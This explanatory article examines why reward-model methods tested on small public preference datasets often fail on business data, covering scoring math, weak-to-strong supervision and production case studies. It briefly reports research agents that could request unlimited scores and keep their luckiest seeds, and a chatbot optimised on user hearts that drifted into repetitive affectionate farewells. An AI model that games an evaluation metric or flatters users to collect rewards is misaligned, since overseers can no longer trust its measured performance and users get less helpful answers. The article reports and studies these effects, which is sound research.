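# Why reward-model results from toy preference tasks often fail on realistic business preference data

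## Reward models, toy preference tasks and business preference data

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives responses to a prompt numerical scores, which are meant to predict which response people will prefer. Companies that build AI assistants train reward models on people's comparisons of responses, then use the scores to pick the better of several responses or to train the assistant. Judgements from experts and customers are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers usually try new training methods on small, clean datasets first. Gains on those datasets often shrink to almost nothing on data from real products and professional work. A few companies have published results on their own data, but most other public evidence about this gap comes from general chat data or from simulations in which a program supplies the labels.

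### From choices to scores

Training starts from preference pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label saying which response somebody preferred. Nobody writes down a score, so some rule has to connect scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It assigns every item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B equal to A's share of their combined strength. If the strength is the exponential of a score r, this becomes

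$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, notes the consequence: adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A score of 3.2 means nothing on its own.

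To build the scorer, engineers usually take an existing language model and attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. Training then adjusts the weights so that the recorded choices become more probable. The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose the model scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person prefers A. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17. The correction to the score difference is also more than twice as strong when the annotator chose B (0.69 against 0.31), because the slope of the loss equals the probability the model gave the rejected response.

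Researchers mostly report pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. This measure ignores the size of the gap between scores. If the annotator chose A, scores of 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B count as correct, and so do scores of 0.41 and 0.40. Guessing yields 50%. Some benchmarks use a different format, which makes their percentages hard to compare with pairwise ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one correct response against three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25%. Annotator agreement, or how often two people judging the same pair choose the same response, also limits how high measured accuracy can go.

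A finished reward model can rank existing responses, for instance to filter training data. It can also be used for best-of-N, where a system samples N responses from a policy model (the language model whose responses the reward model scores) and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training pushes the policy model to increase the score, and the policy model drifts towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training pairs. Much research stops before reinforcement learning. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used the proprietary data behind ChatGPT's reward models, but left out the reinforcement learning step and took the reward model's accuracy as the goal.

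### What separates toy data from business data

A toy preference task is a small, clean and usually public or synthetic set of preference pairs that researchers use for inexpensive experiments. Business preference data consists of judgements or behaviour from real products or professional work, such as expert comparisons, support agents' choices, edits and ratings. The two kinds of data differ in several ways, but these differences need not occur together.

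Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo* is at the artificial end of the range. It is a teaching page where a hidden rule that values correctness and safety above verbosity generates every label. Most datasets in use are less artificial. Nvidia released about 40,000 human-labelled pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), and many public experiments draw on that family of data. For *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 support agents at Airbnb compared suggested replies across more than 5,000 live customer cases.

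| Dimension | Wang and colleagues (general chat) | Zhao and colleagues (business) |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts | Users of public chatbots | Airbnb customers with an open case |
| Which models wrote the responses | 17 commercially usable models, two different ones per prompt | The support system's own models, two suggestions at a time |
| Who judged | Three to five contracted annotators per pair | The agent handling the case |
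| What context the judge had | A conversation of up to 2,000 words, plus internet search | The live case, company policies, reservation status |
| How close the responses are | Pairs with strong disagreement removed, ties left out of training | Whatever two suggestions the system produced, with filtering before training |
| What the label records | A judgement on a six-step scale | A graded judgement and a decision whether to adopt the reply |

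Human labels alone do not make a dataset realistic, and a dataset can be more realistic in some respects than in others. Wang and colleagues used prompts from real people and required annotators of coding pairs to have work experience in software engineering. But they also replaced the assistant's earlier turns in each conversation with newly generated ones, to keep ChatGPT's text out of the data, and annotators saw only the replacements. This was sensible for a public dataset, but no user ever had the resulting conversations. Business data is also cleaned. At Airbnb, an automatic filter removed 34.5% of the examples before the team trained its reply generator.

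Preference pairs differ widely in how similar their two responses are. For one part of their benchmark, Malik and colleagues had a language model rewrite each prompt slightly, so that responses to the rewritten version would be off-topic for the original. A reward model can reject those easily. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert shows a pair that ChatGPT gave a user in a production test, where the two answers are so alike that it is hard to say which is better. He also describes pairs that code can label. One response answers a request for a description of the ocean in all lowercase letters, the other answers the same request without that condition, and a few lines of code can mark the lowercase text as the winner. Such labels are accurate and need no human or model judge, but they measure only one narrow thing.

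The effect of customer context is harder to isolate. Zhao and colleagues compared their live annotation tool with an older process that relied on spreadsheets, production logs and simulated cases. Reviewers checked whether each recorded preference fitted what the agent sent to the customer, and the consistency score rose from 0.635 to 0.832. The tool, the cases and the working situation all changed, so the improvement cannot be attributed to customer context alone. A follow-up on about 2,000 cases rules out annotation timing as an explanation, because with the same tool, annotating during the conversation rather than after it made a negligible difference to preference labels.

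People outside product teams most easily overlook the last row of the table, judgement against behaviour. A behavioural label records what somebody did, such as copying a reply, editing it, giving a thumbs-up or continuing to talk. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the underlying preference from the act of giving feedback and treats a copy as the result of both. A user who didn't copy a reply may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had no reason to copy it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a related problem in a production chat system. Users often skipped the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and gave it to the concrete answer at the end, so a model trained on thumbs-up data came to favour long answers over useful questions. Some labels combine judgement and behaviour. For *The economic trade-offs of large language models*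 (2023), nine customer-service agents read real conversations and judged whether they would use, edit or ignore a suggested message.

### One support reply in both kinds of dataset

Suppose a traveller writes to a booking company: "My flight is cancelled. Can I get my money back for tonight?" Reply A apologises warmly, promises a full refund and lists the steps for claiming it. Reply B says in two sentences that the booking's terms allow a half refund and offers to ask the host for the rest.

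In a typical toy dataset, a contracted annotator reads the message and the two replies but has no booking to look up. Reply A answers the question, sounds kind and gives more detail, so the annotator marks it as better. In the company's own system, the agent opens the reservation, confirms that the terms allow only half, and marks B as significantly better. The same message and replies have now received opposite labels, though neither judge was careless. The agent then rewrites B's opening to sound less curt and sends it. The log now holds a judgement in favour of B and a record of the edit, which the company may code as adoption because the agent used B, or as rejection because the agent did not send B as written.

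Business data from Airbnb suggests that the choice between judgement and behaviour affects a model's performance. Zhao and colleagues trained a reply generator on pairs with a clear preference, and its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766. Its citation score, which measures overlap between the sources the model cites and those a person cites, fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team also used the agents' adoption decisions to filter the training data, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation was 0.137. The experiment trained the generator directly on the pairs, so its results apply to reward models only by analogy.

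### Input shift and preference shift

Datasets can differ through input shift or preference shift. Input shift is a change in the prompts or responses while the way people choose between responses stays the same. A support desk has an input shift if it starts receiving messages in Korean or switches to a model that writes longer replies. Preference shift is a change in which response people prefer for the same prompt and responses. If the booking company starts to offer full refunds for cancelled flights, Reply A becomes the right one. If x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the responses, input shift changes P(x, y₁, y₂) and preference shift changes P(label | x, y₁, y₂). Zhao and colleagues say they retrain on live feedback because product features and user preferences change and policies are continually updated.

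Whether conflicting labels count as a preference shift depends partly on what engineers put in the prompt. If the input contains only the traveller's message and the two replies, the annotator's label and the agent's label contradict each other, and the reward model is subject to a preference shift. Adding the reservation record to the prompt removes the contradiction because the inputs now differ. The distinction matters because a team can fix missing context by adding it to the prompt, but needs new labels if the rule has changed.

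An in-distribution test uses held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses pairs from elsewhere. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues trained on the public HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 data and held back part of it for the in-distribution test. They took their out-of-distribution pairs from Malik and colleagues' benchmark and from *RM-Bench* (2024), another public test set. This is stricter than most evaluations, but a drop between the two tests would mix both kinds of shift, since HelpSteer labels record annotators' preferences while Malik and colleagues label mainly for correctness and compliance with instructions. A model could also pass both tests without ever having been exposed to a company policy. Zhao and colleagues instead split their business data by time, with 90% for training and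 10% for evaluation, which at least exposes a model to some of the drift that occurs in use.

### Three objects of transfer

A result transfers if it was found on one dataset or model and also holds on another. The result can be a trained reward model, a ranking of reward models, or a training method, and evidence about whether one of these transfers is weak evidence about the others.

A trained reward model transfers if its scores still predict preferences for new pairs without retraining. A ranking transfers if the model that is best on one dataset is also best on the other. For example, if two reward models have accuracies of 90% and 85% on a toy task but 68% and 64% on support data, both models have transferred badly, but their ranking has transferred, which is all a team needs to choose between them. A training method transfers if using it to train on new data brings a similar improvement,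 which can happen even when every model trained on the toy data is useless for the business.

Published drops in benchmark scores mostly reflect how well the models perform, and a drop alone does not show whether their order changed. Leading reward models on the original RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on the version by Malik and colleagues, partly because picking one response from four is harder than picking one from two. Malik and colleagues also found that the best reward model for reinforcement learning depends on the policy model, and that results can degrade badly when the two come from different model families. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares orders directly. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N and 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation.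 Two adapted older datasets reached only 0.03 to 0.14. None of these results come from business data, and the correlations are sensitive to small changes in order. All the reported values are odd multiples of 1/35, the pattern that a ranking of six models produces, so swapping two neighbouring models would change a correlation by about 0.06 or more.

Wen and colleagues tested a training method directly in a business setting. The method had done well on public chat pairs, but when they applied it to a helpfulness dataset using Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which they judged to be within the noise.

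### Performance gap recovered

That method belongs to weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a stronger model on labels produced by a weaker one. Burns and colleagues proposed it as a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. The experiment needs three performance figures. A small model trained on true labels gives the weak performance. A large model trained on the small model's labels gives the weak-to-strong performance. The same large model trained on true labels gives the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from weak to ceiling that the method closes:

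$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the weak teacher reaches 60% pairwise accuracy, the student 66% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 6/20, or 0.30. A value of 0 means the student matched its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from true labels. PGR can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

PGR divides by the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling, so it is less reliable when that gap is small. On a test of 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of about 66% has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. If the gap is 20 points, an error of that size in the student's score shifts PGR by about 0.07. If the teacher scores 66%, the student 66.5% and the ceiling 67%, PGR is 0.5, which looks like a better method than before, but the same error could move it down to −1 or up to 2. Errors in the teacher and ceiling scores can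 also make the denominator zero or negative. Scoring all three models on the same pairs cancels part of the noise, but the rest is still divided by a small gap.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in a simulation for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tested whether simple classifiers could recover the right answer from the models' internal activity. On one dataset the floor and the ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and performance gap recovered (PGR) ranged from 5.38 for one classifier to −23.80 for another. They flagged these values as noisy and computed their overall figures by averaging the raw performances before taking the ratio. EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, a set of open-source replications, leaves out four of its 25 datasets because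 teacher, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, so there was no gap to recover.

Wen and colleagues avoided the problem by picking a weak and a strong model with a substantial gap between them. Teams with business data may not be able to do this. Disagreement among annotators lowers the highest accuracy anyone can measure, so the weak and strong models may score only a point or two apart. In that case, the three raw accuracies are more informative than their ratio.

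## Cases where results did and did not carry over

### OpenAI's benchmarks and ChatGPT preferences

In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran the same weak-to-strong experiment on public benchmarks and on the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The public tasks were chess puzzles and 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics, common-sense reasoning and sentiment, that they converted to two-choice questions. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

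Simply training the student on the weak teacher's labels gave very different results on the two tasks. On the language benchmarks, the largest students often reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) above 0.5. On the ChatGPT comparisons, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never exceeded 0.2, even when teacher and student were fairly close in size.

Burns and colleagues then added a confidence loss, which strengthens the student's own predictions when they conflict with the teacher's. If f is the student's predicted probability that an answer is correct, f_w is the teacher's, and f̂ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1, the loss is

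$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard penalty for a mismatch between two probabilities. In effect, the student trains towards a weighted average of the teacher's probability and its own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight on its own prediction, α, rises early in training to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 1. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student still rates the answer as likely correct despite the teacher's low estimate.

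With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Burns and colleagues wrote that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". Their other techniques also did less for the ChatGPT data, apart from one that they tried only there:

| Technique | PGR on language benchmarks | PGR on ChatGPT preference data |
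|---|---|---|
| Training on weak labels alone | Often above 0.5 for the largest students | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |
| Confidence loss | From about 0.25 to nearly 0.80 at the widest gap | Did not work |
| Passing labels up through models of intermediate size | Small improvements | No improvement |
| Stopping training at the best moment, judged by true labels | About 0.15 higher than at the end of training | About 0.05 higher |
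| Extra training on the text of the comparisons, without labels | Not reported | 0.10 to 0.20 higher |

The technique in the last row first trains the strong model to predict the ChatGPT conversations and responses as ordinary text. Combined with well-timed stopping, it brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4. Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same extra training, so the higher PGR does not come from an unfair comparison. However, the stopping rule is unusable in practice because it requires the true labels that the method is supposed to do without. Some of the responses may also have come from people or stronger models, which could have given the student hints that a real application would lack.

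This evidence comes from business data, but the tasks being compared differ in more than how realistic their preferences are. The language benchmarks mostly have right answers and do not record anybody's preference between two responses. The language models were also trained for two passes over the data with early stopping, while the reward models were trained for one pass without it. Accuracies on the ChatGPT task ranged only from roughly 60% to 72%, so a change of one or two points could move PGR considerably. Burns and colleagues list the contrast between the two kinds of task as an open question.

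The gain from the confidence loss was also unreliable on the public benchmarks. EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. As in the original work, the students outperformed their teachers on all 21 usable datasets. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but two statistical tests of the improvement gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which is weak evidence. EleutherAI noted that the curves published by Burns and colleagues predict little benefit at these model sizes, so a method can lose most of its advantage when only the models change.

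### Anthropic's automated study

Wen and colleagues started from public preference pairs, so their study is closer to what a team does when it experiments on a toy task first. They asked whether AI agents could do research on weak-to-strong supervision without help. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models that train in less than two hours. The data were all general chat pairs, with HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 for training and RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 as the out-of-distribution test.

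For a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, drawing labels from the strong model without a teacher, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the teacher judge. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem, each starting from a different, deliberately vague research direction. They shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. After five days and 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000, their best method reached 0.97, although the agents could request unlimited scores and keep the luckiest random seeds.

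The researchers next tried two of the agents' methods on public maths and coding tasks, in which the model judges whether a solution is correct. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's overview of the project, reports that the best method carried over to both tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline for coding. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse. It relied heavily on what the strong model could predict before any training, and those predictions were much poorer for code.

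### How the method tried in production works

Reports differ on which method the researchers took to production. Anthropic writes that it tried the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the effect of the winning method vanished. In their technical post, Wen and colleagues name the EM posterior method, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the public pairs. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between estimating unknown labels and re-estimating the model that depends on them.

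The method treats the weak teacher as an unreliable witness and uses the strong model's own predictions to decide when to overrule it:

1. The strong model, before any training, reads each pair and answers with the letter A or B. The method records the margin m = log p(A) − log p(B), which is positive if the model favours A. It repeats this with several prompt wordings and with the responses in both orders, because a model may favour the letter A regardless of what stands there. Three wordings and two orders give six margins per pair.
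2. For each pair, the method computes four features: the teacher's confidence, the average margin, the spread of the margins, and whether the average margin agrees with the teacher's label.
3. From these features, it estimates how often the teacher says A when A is really better (the true-positive rate, TPR) and how often it says A when B is better (the false-positive rate, FPR). Nobody supplies the true labels. The method chooses the estimates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable, after averaging over both possible truths for each pair.
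4. Bayes' rule combines the teacher's label with the strong model's margin into a probability that A is better. The method then sharpens the confident probabilities and softens the uncertain ones.
5. The strong model trains on these probabilities. Its new predictions help to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, which gives new probabilities for another round of training. The method does this twice.

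At the end, only the trained student is needed to judge new pairs.

The arithmetic of the fourth step shows why margins matter so much. If the margin serves directly as the strong model's log-odds that A is better, and the teacher says A, then

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ is better})}{P(B \text{ is better})} = m + \log\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose the teacher picks A for 70% of the pairs where A is better and 30% of the pairs where B is better. The second term is then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A margin of −2, which strongly favours B, lowers the total to −1.15 and the probability that A is better to 24%, so the label effectively changes to B. A margin of −0.1 leaves the total at 0.75 and the probability at 68%, close to the 70% implied by the teacher's label alone. In this example, the method changes a label only when the margin against it exceeds 0.85.

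If nearly all the margins are close to zero, the student receives labels very close to the teacher's originals, and the margin-based features no longer distinguish reliable labels from unreliable ones. The method is then roughly the same as ordinary training on weak labels, the baseline it was designed to beat.

### The attempt on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues report that when they applied the method to business data with Claude Sonnet 4, even their best configuration gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The gain was small because the untrained model's margins on production comparisons were too weak to correct many labels.

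Weak margins might still usually point towards the better response, in which case rescaling could make them usable. Or they might be weak because the model's choices are close to random, in which case rescaling would only amplify errors. Wen and colleagues do not report which was the case. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the model could do, since they only tried a single-letter forced choice, without letting the model reason first or scoring the probabilities of longer continuations.

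The production experiment used different pairs from the public one, a far larger strong model from another developer, and a new training system. Wen and colleagues publish neither a PGR nor the underlying accuracies for the production run, so it is unclear how large a gap the method could have closed. There is also no published production test of the method that reached 0.97 and held up best on maths and coding. The result shows that one method failed to transfer in one configuration, which doesn't support the conclusion that everything the agents had discovered was useless outside the public data.

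### A method that worked in both places

An earlier Anthropic project with the same lead author had a better outcome. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, presented a way to label preference pairs with neither a weak teacher nor human labels. They call it internal coherence maximisation. It searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another and that contain no contradictions. The score of a candidate set is

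$$U = \alpha \cdot \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

where xᵢ is an example and yᵢ its label. It would be a contradiction, for instance, to label response A better than B and also B better than A. The search typically begins with eight randomly labelled examples. It then picks one example at a time, gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others, and keeps the new label if U rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a label that lowers U, which helps it escape from a poor starting point.

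Wen, Ankner and colleagues first tested the method on three public tasks. On the two with right answers, checking maths solutions and spotting common misconceptions, models trained on the method's labels did as well as models trained on the true ones. On the third, general chat preferences from the Alpaca dataset, the method clearly outperformed training on crowdworkers' labels. The researchers found these results suspiciously good, so they deleted the labels from the data file and ran the method again, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and another model.

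They then moved to Claude Sonnet 4, using a version of the search adapted to longer inputs. They trained one reward model on 5,000 preference pairs labelled by this method and another on production-grade human labels, then used each to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

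This counts as a successful transfer to a production setting, with two reservations. The method beat human labels on Alpaca but only tied with them in production, perhaps because production-grade labels are better than one crowdworker's judgement per pair. The scores also came from Claude Opus 4's production reward model, so people using the two assistants might not have rated them equally.

The experiment also makes the suspicion about the later failure more plausible. Both methods depend on what a pretrained model can already predict about the better response. On the three public tasks, asking the models directly without examples was often no more accurate than guessing, even with a carefully optimised prompt, while the coherence search obtained good labels from the same models. A model can therefore answer a direct question poorly even when it can distinguish the better response. However,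 the two projects used different production pairs, and nobody has published a test of the coherence search on the pairs where the EM posterior method failed.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also built a case where their own method had to fail. They generated pairs of poems and labelled the one that mentioned the sun as better. The model received no hint of this rule, and its accuracy stayed at chance. This was a simulation, but many businesses have rules that a pretrained model could not infer, such as the refund terms in the cancelled-flight example.

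### The same reward models on different tests

The cases so far concern training methods. The evidence on finished reward models is wider but comes almost entirely from public data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for many models on seven benchmarks. The table shows the scores of ten of these models on four of the benchmarks, in percent. The original RewardBench tests whether a model can identify the better of two responses in chat, safety and reasoning. RewardBench 2 is its harder successor. PPE Preference consists of real people's choices in general chat, and RM-Bench tests whether a model can still judge content correctly when responses differ in style.

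| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias 8B | 89.0 | 64.8 | 59.2 | 71.3 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 56.3 | 61.0 | 72.1 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 60.6 | 69.2 |
| Skywork Llama 8B (v0.2) | 93.1 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| Nemotron 70B | 93.9 | 76.7 | 64.2 | 72.2 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B (v0.2) | 94.3 | 75.3 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| LDL-Reward Gemma 27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 62.4 | 71.0 |
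| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 75.4 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 74.4 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 92.8 |

The first eight rows are older models. Their average falls from 92.6 on RewardBench to 62.2 on PPE Preference, where disagreement among annotators holds down any model's score. The order of the models hardly changes, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between the two columns. On RM-Bench, the average falls less, to 70.4, but the rank correlation with RewardBench is only 0.17. A team that used RewardBench to choose among these models would have chosen fairly well for PPE Preference and almost at random for RM-Bench. With only eight models, these correlations are rough.

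Similarity among the models may also partly explain the agreement with PPE Preference. Liu and colleagues note that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model or have very similar training data. The small Skywork-V2 model, which was trained on a different collection of pairs, is an exception. It scores almost ten points below INF-ORM on RewardBench but about one point above it on PPE Preference.

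Improvements on one benchmark also carry over unevenly to others. LDL-Reward beats the older Skywork Gemma model by 0.7 points on RewardBench but trails it on four of the other six benchmarks. Liu and colleagues compared reward models derived from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and found that every variant with a modified loss function had a lower average score than the original Skywork model. They caution that this result covers only one model family.

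Skywork-Reward-V2 kept the standard Bradley-Terry loss and improved through its training data, 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had checked. Compared with the older Skywork Llama model of the same size, it gained only 3.3 points on RewardBench, where there was little room left to improve, but 15.1 on PPE Preference and 28.1 on RM-Bench. Anyone looking only at RewardBench would have missed most of the progress. However, the pairs came from more than 40 public sources and may resemble public benchmarks more than they resemble any company's data.

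Scores for the same model can also differ between papers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the older Skywork Llama model at 79.1% on RewardBench 2, whereas Liu and colleagues list it at 71.8%. The two teams presumably ran or scored the test differently, and the 7.3-point gap is larger than many reported gains. In the 2026 paper's table, the same model scores 79.5% on HelpSteer3, 57.4% on the WQ_Arena test and 53.2% on the WPB test, the last of which is close to guessing. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied user preferences, reports 69.97% pairwise accuracy and 49.27% best-of-N accuracy for the best of 24 reward models, though the best-of-N task is harder by design.

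Scoring two reward models on the same pairs is a fairer comparison, because differences in difficulty cannot explain a gap between them. *DualEval* (2026) did this with votes from a chatbot arena, where people compare two anonymous answers. Its proprietary reward model predicted 73.9% of the winners on coding prompts and 74.2% on general prompts, while a public model predicted 57.3% and 59.6%. The samples are small. On 195 coding pairs, the public model was only about two standard errors above guessing, and on 200 miscellaneous pairs it trailed the proprietary model by six points, which could be chance. The votes are also general chat data rather than business data, even though one of the models belongs to a company.

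### Reports from live products

Few companies publish what happened when they used a reward model or training method in a product, and those that do have more reason to report successes than failures. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often results fail to carry over. Most also start from the company's own data, so they show that reward models can work in business settings, but not whether toy results would have predicted this.

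Meta's chatbot provides the most detailed example. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a response with a heart (a "Love Reaction"). Only about 0.1% of responses receive one, so the training set of a million responses included extra positive cases to bring their share to 10%. To check the model, the team used it to score answers from ten versions of the chatbot that had already gone through live tests, using a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in those tests.

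The team then used these scores in training. In a live test with at least a million prompts per group, a chatbot with a small weight on the new reward received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and one with a larger weight received 28% more. If the baseline was near the usual 0.1%, the larger increase is about three extra hearts per 10,000 responses. The version with the larger weight also lost more on the team's helpfulness score, and heavy optimisation led to repetitive farewells that sent the user love. Han and colleagues had trained on the same behaviour that they later measured, in the same product, so their result shows that an offline score can predict live behaviour when the two match this closely.

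Another production system, *CharacterFlywheel*, relies less on user signals. Its main reward comes from a model of curated preferences, and models of user behaviour only supplement it. The developers say that user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, while they could control the quality and composition of preference data.

*PageLLM* (2025), one of two reports from search, uses rewards for whole result pages and for individual items. Its developers ran a test with over 10 million users on a commercial shopping site for more than a week. Purchases, clicks and the other main measures improved, and they concluded that their offline gains had carried over. During the rollout, though, the site used the page-level reward as one more input to its existing ranking system, a narrower use than the offline experiments might suggest. Of the live reports, *PageLLM* is the closest to a test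 of transfer because it compares an offline gain with a live one.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a live test on RedNote, a Chinese social platform, in which each group received 10% of the traffic. More users spent time reading answers from a model trained with several separate rewards than answers from the production baseline. The researchers take this as a sign that their rewards capture general principles of search. This single comparison cannot establish that, because the baseline was not trained with reinforcement learning, and a model trained with any reasonable reward might have beaten it.

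Transfer can also run from real use to public tests. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on feedback extracted from real, general-purpose chatbot conversations with many kinds of users, without any human-labelled preference pairs. On standard benchmarks these models matched or outperformed conventional reward models, and the larger of two versions did consistently better. These results suggest that noisy feedback from real use can teach a reward model much of what clean public benchmarks measure, although strong results on those benchmarks do not guarantee success on feedback from real use.

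## First explanation: realistic labels carry a weaker signal

A method may work as well on business data as on toy data but seem to gain nothing because the labels are too noisy to show the improvement. Suppose the booking company's system suggests two replies to the traveller with the cancelled flight, and both correctly state that half the money is refundable. One agent picks the shorter reply, but another would have picked the warmer one. If most of the company's preference pairs are like this, a good reward model will score barely higher than a mediocre one. Missing context adds more noise, because a judge who cannot open the reservation has to guess which refund terms apply.

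### Clean datasets leave out the close calls

Public datasets contain fewer such pairs partly because researchers remove them. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a set of general chat pairs from Nvidia, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had several annotators judge each pair, with no option for a tie. They kept the three most similar judgements per pair, then dropped the pair if those three still differed widely or averaged close to zero. This removed about three in ten pairs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Part of that rise is automatic, because the researchers measured agreement after discarding the judgements that disagreed most.

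Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, measured how consistent labels are on close pairs. They took 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of chat comparisons, and sorted them by the gap between the scores a reward model gave the two responses. GPT-4 then labelled each pair 12 times. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same label all 12 times on fewer than 40%, and it split 9 to 3 or closer on nearly as many. In the fifth with the largest gaps, it gave the same label every time on more than half, and 83% of its labels matched the original human ones. Human labellers might be more or less consistent than GPT-4.

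Close pairs still carry some information. The HelpSteer2 annotators had also rated each response separately, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Dropping every close pair therefore discards real preferences along with the noise.

### How often experts agree on professional work

The most detailed public figures on professional work come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's deliverable with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed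 with the experts 66% of the time. OpenAI used the comparisons to rank models rather than to train a reward model, and each pair sets a model's work against a person's, but the results give an idea of how often careful professionals agree when they have time and the relevant files.

Many of these choices were between two usable pieces of work. OpenAI asked additional experts to review cases where GPT-5 had lost to the human. They rated about 29% of GPT-5's deliverables as bad or catastrophic and thought another 23% were better than the human's. The remaining deliverables, roughly half, were acceptable but weaker than the human's.

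The 71% is not simply the share of cases in which two experts made the same choice. Patwardhan and colleagues score each judgement H as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two experts is the average of

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

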